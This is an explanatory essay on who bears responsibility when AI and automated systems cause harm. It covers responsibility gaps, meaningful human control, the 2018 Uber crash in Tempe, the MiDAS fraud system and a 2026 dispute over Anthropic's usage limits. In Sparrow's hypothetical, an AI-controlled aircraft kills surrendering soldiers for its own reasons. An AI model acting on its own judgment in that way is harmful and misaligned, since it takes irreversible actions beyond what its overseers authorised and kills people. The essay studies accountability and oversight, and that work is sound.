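A more important question is how much a person has to predict to be responsible. Suppose a manufacturer knows that 97% of its lifts perform within 1% of the optimum. Matthias dismisses such figures because they do not guarantee that a particular lift will perform that well. Critics can reply that we often hold people responsible for risks they knew only as percentages.

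### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine has made no targeting error. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial for this war crime, and argues:

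1. A weapon is permissible in war only if someone can normally be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if its autonomy led it to choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because orders influence the weapon's choices without determining them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot undergo punishment.
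5. Since nobody else is available, using such a weapon is wrong.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect for the enemy. If nobody answers for a killing, he writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin", and we deny their relatives an explanation of who killed them and why. He makes an exception for occasional accidents.

Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier. Child soldiers make decisions in battle that their commanders do not fully control, but they understand too little to be morally responsible for those decisions. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons will end up in the same position, too autonomous for the officer to be responsible for what they do, but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves. In 2007, he did not think any existing weapon had reached that point.

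It is debatable whether a machine can occupy that position. If Porter and colleagues are right that AI systems have no choice in how they act, a weapon's role in a killing is only causal. Sparrow himself says that when an entity's role is only causal, any responsibility belongs to the person who put it there.

### People who knowingly took a risk

According to *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), many scholars respond to these arguments by looking for ways to fill the gaps, while others deny that the gaps exist or need a response.

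The most direct objection is that people can foresee a type of harm without being able to predict each instance. The manager could not have known that the agent would suspend this family, but he knew he was risking other people's income by using it on households nobody had tested it on. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame similarly depends on how likely a person thought the harm was.

Matthias and Sparrow anticipated this objection. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without warning of their dangers, but he considers this separate from responsibility for what a lift does on a given day. Sparrow agrees that an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But armies want smart weapons because they expect them to be more reliable than artillery, so he concludes that the weapons' autonomy must involve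 more than unpredictability. These weapons differ from artillery because they, rather than the officer, choose the targets.

Their argument is strongest when everyone has been careful. Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. A healthy patient who receives a false diagnosis may suffer a great deal, but the designers made a sensible choice and everybody knew the system's limits. If taking the risk was not wrong, the patient cannot blame anyone for taking it.

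But the same is true of ordinary accidents. Matthias says that when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. His claim that learning machines create a new problem depends on their unavoidable errors being too common or too serious to treat like accidents. Nissenbaum's barriers are also a reason to check whether an error was unavoidable, and the one in the benefits office was avoidable.

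### Responsibility of the institution

Even if no employee is to blame, the city may be. It decided to let an agent stop payments, kept the savings and could have organised its checks better. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke gives Sparrow a related answer, arguing that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, along with rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

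Isaac Taylor doubts that this reply achieves much. He found that some existing philosophical models of collective responsibility do not fit the use of AI. Others do fit, but the responsibility they identify does not remove the problems that people associate with having nobody responsible. Thompson's objection also applies, because blaming only the city treats the director and the caseworker alike.

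Another difficulty is that harm often involves several organisations. The city, the software seller and the developer of the underlying model have no common management. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people cannot bear any responsibility beyond that of its members. Van de Poel and his co-authors allow that a loose group can bear such responsibility, provided that we could reasonably expect its members to organise themselves to prevent a harm. A city and a seller with a contract between them seem to qualify, since they could have agreed to share test results.

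It may also be possible to blame the members of a loose group without treating the group as an agent. In an example from *Being implicated*, a beam traps a man in a collapsing house, and three passersby who are unaware of one another ignore his cries. Saving him would have taken any two of them. No single person's indifference explains his death, but it seems fitting to be indignant at each of them over it. This reasoning applies to the people at the benefits office to the extent that they were careless. It doesn't apply to the case of the patient with the false diagnosis, because the system's designers, unlike the passersby, did nothing wrong.

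### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a military conflict. They propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous machines will do, including actions outside that person's control. The head of service could make a similar promise to the families in the city.

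Sparrow had already considered holding the officer responsible, but thought it would be unfair to punish someone for a machine's choices. The officer's consent weakens that objection, since people can take on burdens that nobody could fairly impose on them, but how much it does so depends on how free the consent is. A junior caseworker who has to sign such a promise to keep her job could become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

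Defenders of the gap can also point out that the promise does not make anyone guilty. In Matthias's account, operators accept responsibility when they switch on an ordinary machine, but they also gain control, because they know what the machine will do. Someone who signs a blank check gains no such control. The family benefits from having a person who must explain what happened and put it right, but nobody has wronged the family unless making the promise was itself reckless.

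Thompson's observation about political leaders suggests that a head of service who accepts responsibility should face real consequences, and that the city should still investigate what everyone else did.

### Whether the gap is a separate problem

Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the Gap* (2024), and at greater length in a 2025 paper of the same name, that AI has not created a new kind of responsibility gap. He considers three views of what AI systems are. If they are moral agents that can be responsible, he thinks we should understand them through the idea of a collective agent that is responsible as a whole. If they are moral agents that cannot be responsible, or are not moral agents at all, he thinks the gap is an instance of the problem of many hands.

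The benefits office fits Llorca Albareda's argument well, because most of the excuses in the table would still apply if a paper checklist had given the same bad advice as the agent. He does think that AI adds new things to be responsible for, such as large databases and the criteria used in training, and that AI systems are more numerous and widespread than other technologies.

A defender of the responsibility gap could answer with the case of a lone inventor. She builds a learning robot, trains it and uses it at home, where it injures a visitor in a way she could not have predicted. Only one person contributed, but Matthias's argument still applies. Llorca Albareda's critics could also say that reducing one problem to another does not solve it. If the family's case is a problem of many hands in the strict sense, there is still no individual to blame.

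The inventor's case is a serious objection to the reduction, but few AI systems have such a simple history. For most organisations, the practical lesson is to look for responsible people among the contributors before concluding that no one is responsible.

### Tracking and tracing

Matthias took his idea of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who say that a responsible person must control her behaviour "in a suitable sense". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven started from the same philosophers and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They developed a theory of meaningful human control, a phrase that comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain its two necessary conditions:

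- Tracking: the system, including the people who work with it, responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it has a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects.

A thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature, regardless of the humidity. Someone who accepts every new job that pays more, whatever the work, is tracking money. Now suppose the benefits agent has equally weak evidence of fraud against two families, one of which receives larger payments. If it suspends only the larger payments, it is tracking recoverable money, but the relevant reason for a suspension is evidence of fraud.

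Neither condition for control requires a person to be present when the system acts. What a system tracks depends heavily on its objective and design, which people choose long before it acts. Tracing requires a person who understands the system, and that person can be a designer. An agent that suspended payments overnight, with nobody watching, could in principle meet both conditions if it responded to the right reasons and someone who understood it had set its limits.

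By contrast, the caseworker's approval may contribute to neither if she approves nearly everything regardless of the evidence and does not understand the score on her screen. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make the same point about a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off an AI system's recommendations. They say a person should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.

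The tracing condition is hard to meet when people divide the work. The analyst understands the threshold, the manager knows the households, and the seller's engineers understand the model, but perhaps no one person understands enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore require more than the original theory did. Everyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should be aware of their responsibility at the time. It should also be easy to trace any consequence back to the human decisions that led to it, which requires records of those decisions.

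Tracking is also difficult because people disagree about which reasons matter. In the hiring example, the employer may want more applicants while the applicants want a say in how they present themselves. The conditions do not settle such conflicts, and critics complain that meaningful human control is ill-defined.

The theory does not show that somebody is responsible for every harm an AI system causes. If a system fails the tracing condition, nobody may be responsible for the harm it causes. But the theory offers a way to recognise such systems early enough to change them or decide against using them. This is close to the view of Sparrow, who concluded that armies should not deploy weapons for which nobody can be responsible.

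### Duties assigned in advance

An organisation can make responsibility easier to find by deciding beforehand who must do what. Thompson calls this "design responsibility". Investigators first separate individuals' mistakes from defects in the organisation's structure. The organisation then names people to monitor and correct that structure. If they neglect this duty, we know whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the harm.

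The benefits office could require its head of service to confirm that the agent has passed a test on each new type of household before anyone uses it for those households. Ignorance would then be a much weaker excuse, because finding out would be part of the job. The duty would have to meet Porter and colleagues' standards for a fair role, so the head of service would need the test results, time to review them and the power to refuse.

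Thompson's cases show why such duties need to be specific. The 9/11 Commission chose not to blame individuals and attributed much of the failure to a lack of "imagination". Thompson objects that nobody could use this finding to redesign a particular office. Before the Deepwater Horizon spill, one US agency was responsible for both promoting and regulating oil drilling, and the government later split it into three. By the same logic, the person who checks the benefits agent should not also have to meet the target for money recovered.

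One drawback is that overseers add to the number of people involved. They need oversight too, as do the people who oversee them, with no natural place to stop. Thompson suggests limiting this repetition by giving overseers a different task from that of the people they watch. For example, after the financial crisis that began in 2007, the US Senate backed a board that would choose, in place of the bank, which agency rated a new bond. The board would not check the ratings themselves. Congress dropped the proposal from the final law. In the benefits office, an overseer could likewise check the tests and the error rates without deciding each case again.

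Independence is also hard to combine with expertise. The people who know most about oil drilling tend to come from the industry, and only the seller's engineers may fully understand a city's agent. Thompson favours adding a citizens' council to represent the people who would suffer from mistakes. Benefit claimants could sit on it, but they would need technical staff to help them question the seller.

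Assigned duties cannot prevent every harm. The head of service might check every test properly, and the agent might still suspend an innocent family's payments for a reason no reasonable test would have revealed. Nobody would deserve blame, but the city could still have assigned someone the duty to restore the payments quickly and compensate the family for the loss.

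## Following one fatal accident through the organisation behind it

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It covers the software, the operator, the company and the state's rules, so readers can trace the last few seconds back to choices people made months earlier. Two ideas from safety research help to organise those choices.

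### Rasmussen's levels

Jens Rasmussen spent decades studying industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argues that people at many levels of society jointly control any dangerous process. Laws, rules and plans pass down through the levels, and people at each level fill in details for their own circumstances. Reports on what is happening pass back up. His accident maps have six levels, which in Tempe would contain:

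1. Government policy and budgets: the federal government and Arizona's governor.
2. Regulators and associations: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and Arizona's Department of Transportation.
3. Local government planning: the city of Tempe, which altered the road's central strip after the crash.
4. Company planning: the managers of Uber's test division.
5. Physical processes and people's activities: the drive itself, the operator and Herzberg.
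6. Equipment and surroundings: the car, its software and the road.

Rasmussen thinks accidents usually develop slowly. People at every level are under pressure to save money and effort, so their work drifts towards the limits of what is safe. A well-designed system has several defences, which makes the drift harder to notice because losing one has no visible effect while the others hold. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987, different people had made decisions about the ship's design, its loads, the harbour and the timetable. Each was trying to keep costs down in one part of the business, and none could see the whole situation. Once work has drifted this close to the limits, a normal variation in one person's behaviour can set off the accident, and if it doesn't, something else probably will.

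He also explains why investigators so often blame the person closest to the accident. Nobody follows every instruction exactly, because instructions can't anticipate every situation and people have to juggle several tasks at once. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule.

### Controllers, commands and feedback

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a related model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and described it in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. STAMP describes an organisation as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. A controller can be a regulator, a manager, an operator or software.

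Each controller relies on a "process model", its picture of whatever it is controlling. Accidents often occur when that picture is wrong, as Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, explains. A controller can then cause harm even though every component works as its designers intended. Thomas lists four kinds of unsafe control action, which braking illustrates well:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires. The car fails to brake for a pedestrian.
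- The controller gives an unsafe command. The car brakes hard on a clear motorway with traffic close behind.
- The controller gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The car brakes when it is already too close to stop.
- The controller stops a command too soon or continues it for too long. The car releases its brakes before it has stopped.

Analysts can use the model before anything has gone wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides this work into four steps: identifying the losses and hazards to avoid, drawing the controllers and the links between them, looking for unsafe control actions, and working out what could lead to each one. A companion method, CAST, uses the same model to investigate accidents.

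### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. According to the NTSB, its classification then changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
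| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and along the neighbouring lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors worked, but the software could not predict where Herzberg was going. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would generally follow their lanes. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not built it to predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

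Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had encountered jaywalkers, and the company used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters. But its software did not account for jaywalkers. The relevant decision point is the place of use, because Uber chose to test this software at up to 45 mph, by day and night, on a road where the hazard was foreseeable.

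After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to account for jaywalking. In the company's own simulation, a version from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

### The choices about braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such situations, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. The company worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

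When the second ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The alarm therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber's test division chose these settings. Removing the delay, which looks like the worst of them, would not have been enough to prevent the collision. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had braked as hard as its limits allowed from the start of the one-second delay, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s mph.

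The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber, with Volvo's help, had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies feared that their radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands from the two systems.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research in the UK recreated the conditions on a closed course, where the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

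The technical obstacle was real, but Uber and Volvo overcame it within nine months of the crash. By December 2018, Uber had changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority.

### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then made recording easier with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, so the company could run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a safeguard, because a second person could have spotted a hazard and reminded the driver of her duties. The change also gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road.

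On the night of the crash, the operator was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down towards it 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. Company policy banned phones. The operator said she had been using the tablet, but its records did not match her account.

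The operator's failure was also predictable. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, a problem related to automation bias. Uber seldom reviewed the videos from the cameras inside its cars, yet in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

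Two people therefore each controlled part of the "approval and override" decision point. The operator controlled where she looked, while whoever approved the staffing change determined how much depended on her looking in the right place.

### Safety management and the state's rules

Uber's test division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also handled a safety manager's duties, despite lacking experience in safety, so the same person was responsible for running the tests and judging whether they were safe. After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing.

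The division's managers could easily have formed the wrong picture of the risk. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Managers could learn little from these figures about the risk that an operator might not be watching the road. Rasmussen writes that no control system performs better than "its measuring channel". The cabin videos were such a channel and could have alerted managers to this risk, but Uber hardly used them.

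Arizona had even less information. Under a 2015 executive order, the state required little more than a person, inside or outside the car, who could direct its movement if necessary. A new order, issued less than three weeks before the crash, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement. Uber's cars had an operator, so the company submitted nothing. The governor could stop the tests, and did so eight days after Herzberg's death.

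At the federal level, NHTSA invited companies to submit safety reports but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had a California permit to test with an operator.

It is harder to say what stricter rules would have changed. California required companies to apply for a permit and train their operators, but the NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had examined whether such rules improve safety.

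The main choices can be sorted by decision point and by kind of unsafe control action:

| Choice | Who held it | Decision point | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing where jaywalking was foreseeable | Uber's test division | Place of use | Unsafe command |
| Switching off Volvo's emergency braking | Uber's test division, with Volvo's cooperation | Settings | Unsafe command |
| Delaying and limiting the software's braking | Uber's test division | Settings | Late or missing command |
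| Removing the second operator | Uber's test division | Approval and override | Safeguard stopped too soon |
| Watching a phone | The operator | Approval and override | Late command |
| Running tests without a safety manager or regular video checks | The test division's leaders | Approval and override; stopping | Missing command |
| Allowing tests without a safety review | Arizona's governor and Department of Transportation | Place of use; stopping | Missing command |

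### The charges and the moral crumple zone

In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney in Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors charged no one else, whether at Uber, at Volvo or in the state government.

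In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analyses several well-known accidents and their media coverage, and names this pattern. A moral crumple zone is a case in which people assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen by accident or by design.

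The Tempe operator fits the description only in part. Unlike the remote operator of the cargo ship in Porter and colleagues' example, who lost his connection and could do nothing, she could have prevented the crash. She also broke a rule she knew, so she seems to deserve some blame. But she had no control over the disabled brakes, the silent one-second delay or the empty passenger seat, and she was the only person to face criminal punishment.

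The available evidence may have contributed to this. A camera recorded the operator's glances, which investigators could time to within a fraction of a second. The NTSB report attributes the design choices mostly to the company and doesn't say which engineer proposed the delay or which manager approved it. Criminal negligence requires proof about a particular defendant, which is much easier to provide for a person on video than for a decision made over several meetings. Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely, as a Florida jury did in 2025 between Tesla and a driver using its Autopilot.

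### Whether to rank causes and assign blame

A STAMP analysis of the Tempe accident would list places to intervene without naming a main cause or a culprit. STAMP's supporters consider this a strength. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns against "root cause seduction", the comforting belief that fixing one cause will prevent the next accident. Investigators who hold this belief tend to stop at operator error or a technical fault, and the organisation keeps having the same accident. The course notes also warn against focusing on blame. In *The Field Guide*, a handbook on human error, Dekker (2017) similarly denies that accidents have a root or primary cause. He attributes them to several factors, each necessary but sufficient only in combination.

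The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. It listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as further factors. This ranking had little to do with where the NTSB thought change would help, since none of its six recommendations concerned the operator. It addressed them to NHTSA, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle officials and Uber.

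The ranking may still have affected how people saw the case. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. But a reader who learns that the operator was the probable cause and that Uber contributed could easily take this as a verdict on blame.

Critics of the blame-free approach worry that it lets everyone avoid responsibility. Thompson's complaint about blaming only the organisation applies here, because someone who approved a dangerous change can blame "the system" as easily as someone who had no say in it. Porter and colleagues recognise the danger that some people will carry too much responsibility and others will evade it.

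The two sides are partly asking different questions. A company that wants to prevent the next crash needs its staff to report mistakes, and they are less likely to do so if they expect punishment. A bereaved family may want to know who wronged them. The same diagram of controllers can help with both, because it records what each person could decide and what information reached them. Those facts help show whether a person had control and could have foreseen the harm, which are conditions for blame. People escape blame after a blame-free investigation only if no other inquiry follows, or if the next one examines only the operator.

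Declining to rank causes also makes it harder for an organisation with a limited budget to decide which weakness to fix first. In Tempe, the evidence is strongest for keeping Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Simulations and a physical test both suggest that it would have prevented the collision or made it much less severe, and it would have worked even with an inattentive operator. An analyst can use STAMP to identify such a safeguard, but deciding to put it first requires an estimate of what would have happened with it in place.

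### Use on AI systems

Safety researchers have begun to apply the method to general-purpose AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses the forward-looking version on the most capable models. It recommends starting early in a product's life, when the results can still influence the design and may prevent costly repairs, but says the method also helps with systems already in use.

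The benefits office could apply the same steps to its agent. The loss to avoid is that an eligible family goes without income. The controllers include the agent itself as well as the staff who make decisions about it. The four kinds of unsafe control action then suggest specific failures to look for:

- The agent does not restore payments after a family proves that it is eligible.
- The agent suspends payments to a family that has done nothing wrong.
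- The agent suspends payments before the caseworker has seen a document that would clear the family.
- The agent keeps a temporary suspension in place after the reason for it has gone.

For each failure, the office would ask who could prevent it and whether that person gets the necessary information in time. The director's main feedback is the amount of money recovered, which does not separate fraud from wrongful suspensions. The director would also need to know how many suspensions the office later reversed and how long those families went without money.

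## Deciding whether to buy a system and on what terms

The director can find out how many suspensions the office reversed only if the agent keeps records and the seller has to share them. The office settles this when it buys the agent. A buyer decides both whether to have such a system and what the contract will let each side do with it.

### Whether to have a system at all

If the office refuses to buy the agent, it prevents every harm the agent would have caused, but some wrongful suspensions will still happen because caseworkers who review claims by hand also make mistakes. The agent therefore has to be better than the best alternative, which might be more caseworkers, a clearer claim form, or a program that lists suspicious payments but cannot stop them. The office will find it easier to compare these options if it starts from a problem, such as "we lose $2 million a year to fraud", rather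 than a product, such as "we need an AI agent".

### What the contract settles

If the office does buy, six kinds of contract term determine what its staff can do later:

| Term | What it settles | Who depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance requirements | How well the agent must work, and for which households | The director |
| Access for testing | Whether the office can try the agent on its own past cases | The manager |
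| Logs | What the agent records about each suspension, and who can read it | The caseworker, and families who appeal |
| Control of updates | Whether the seller can change the model without the office's consent | The analyst |
| Limits on use | What the seller forbids the office to do with the agent | The manager |
| Right to suspend or leave | Whether the office can stop using the agent and take its data elsewhere | The head of service |

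A system can meet a badly chosen performance requirement and still do harm. Suppose the contract requires 99% accuracy, and 100 of the city's 10,000 claims are fraudulent. The agent flags 100 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent and 50 are honest. It also misses the other 50 frauds, so it makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 claims. It is therefore 99% accurate and meets the contract, yet half the families it flags have done nothing wrong. A limit on the share of flags that turn out to be wrong would protect these families better.

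A model update can undo the office's careful choice of threshold. If the new version gives higher risk scores to the same claims, the analyst's threshold will flag more families even though nobody at the office changed it. The office could detect this if the contract let it test each version before it goes live.

Specifying what a system should log is harder than it looks. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which surveyed organisations that use algorithmic systems for tasks such as hiring and purchasing, examines how record-keeping requirements reshape oversight. It points out that deciding what to record probably takes a detailed understanding of how the system works. A first-time buyer may not have that understanding when it signs the contract, so it may ask for the wrong records.

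### Knowledge and control in the supply chain

A city often buys its agent from an integrator, a company that builds a product around another company's model. The model's maker knows how it trained and tested the model but has never seen the city's claims. The integrator wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the payment system. The city knows its households and controls the agent's daily use, but may be unable to inspect either company's work.

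Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe how these supply chains spread responsibility over many organisations. Each organisation can see only part of the chain, and the researchers call the limit of its view the "accountability horizon". *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that few studies have documented the relationships between companies in real supply chains.

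*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may never learn of a risk. A supplier may know of the risk but not disclose it, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created one. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' products interact, and appear only in use.

A duty to disclose known problems deals with only the first reason. For the other two, somebody has to test the assembled system on the buyer's own cases. The city has a contract only with the integrator, so to hear about changes to the underlying model, it needs the integrator to get the same promise of disclosure from the model's maker. The paper recommends allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, without reducing the user's own share.

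### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency bought an automated system under severe financial pressure. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired private companies to help build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to check eligibility and detect fraud.

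The agency wanted to automate as much of the claims process as possible, according to Justia's summary of a later lawsuit, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). MiDAS used logic trees, or sequences of fixed rules. For example, it found claimants guilty of fraud if they did not return a questionnaire or if they gave certain multiple-choice answers.

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The state reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of those it reviewed, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Estimates of the total number of false accusations range from 20,000 or more (Courthouse News) to more than 40,000 (Michigan Public, 2020). A fraud finding ended a person's benefits immediately and could bring a penalty of four times the disputed amount, which the state collected by taking wages and tax refunds.

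Ignorance of the technology is a weak excuse for the agency that bought MiDAS. The system did not learn its rules from data, so anyone who read the rule about questionnaires could have foreseen that it would accuse honest people who had moved house or missed a letter. The agency could have ordered software that sent such cases to an employee. Its wish to automate as much as possible therefore contributed greatly to the harm.

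Three claimants sued agency officials and the software companies SAS, Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions over Michigan's use of MiDAS. In an early ruling, which Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* summarises, a federal appeals court let a due process claim against the officials go ahead. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that in 2023 a divided panel of the same court sharply criticised the state's use of MiDAS but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury. They had qualified immunity, which protects US officials from such claims unless they violated a clearly established right. The officials' appeal did not concern the companies' liability.

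Other claimants sued the state agency itself, which raised procedural objections. The Michigan Supreme Court revived their case, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million. The officials in the federal appeal did not pay. It troubles Thompson when an institution pays, its officials do not, and nobody examines what each official did.

### Whether a supplier may limit use

In 2026, Anthropic's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare led to a legal fight with the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The fullest public record is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the department had always included both bans. In autumn 2025 the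 department asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but refused to drop those two.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March.

The government's main argument is about who should decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal, accepts that a company may turn down government business but says a company should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The department also questioned Claude's reliability, warning in an internal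 memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation. The memorandum's author later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

Anthropic based its argument on its knowledge of the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company also believed that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

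Some technical facts were undisputed by the time of the California ruling. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The department and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. The department therefore controlled how the model was used, though it knew less than Anthropic about how the model worked.

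On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond first. The law behind this designation covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that the law did not apply to Anthropic. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

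On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system. The majority held that the word implies no bad motive, so the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges also answered the argument that Anthropic cannot alter an installed model, reasoning that the department will need new versions and Anthropic decides how to train them.

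Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

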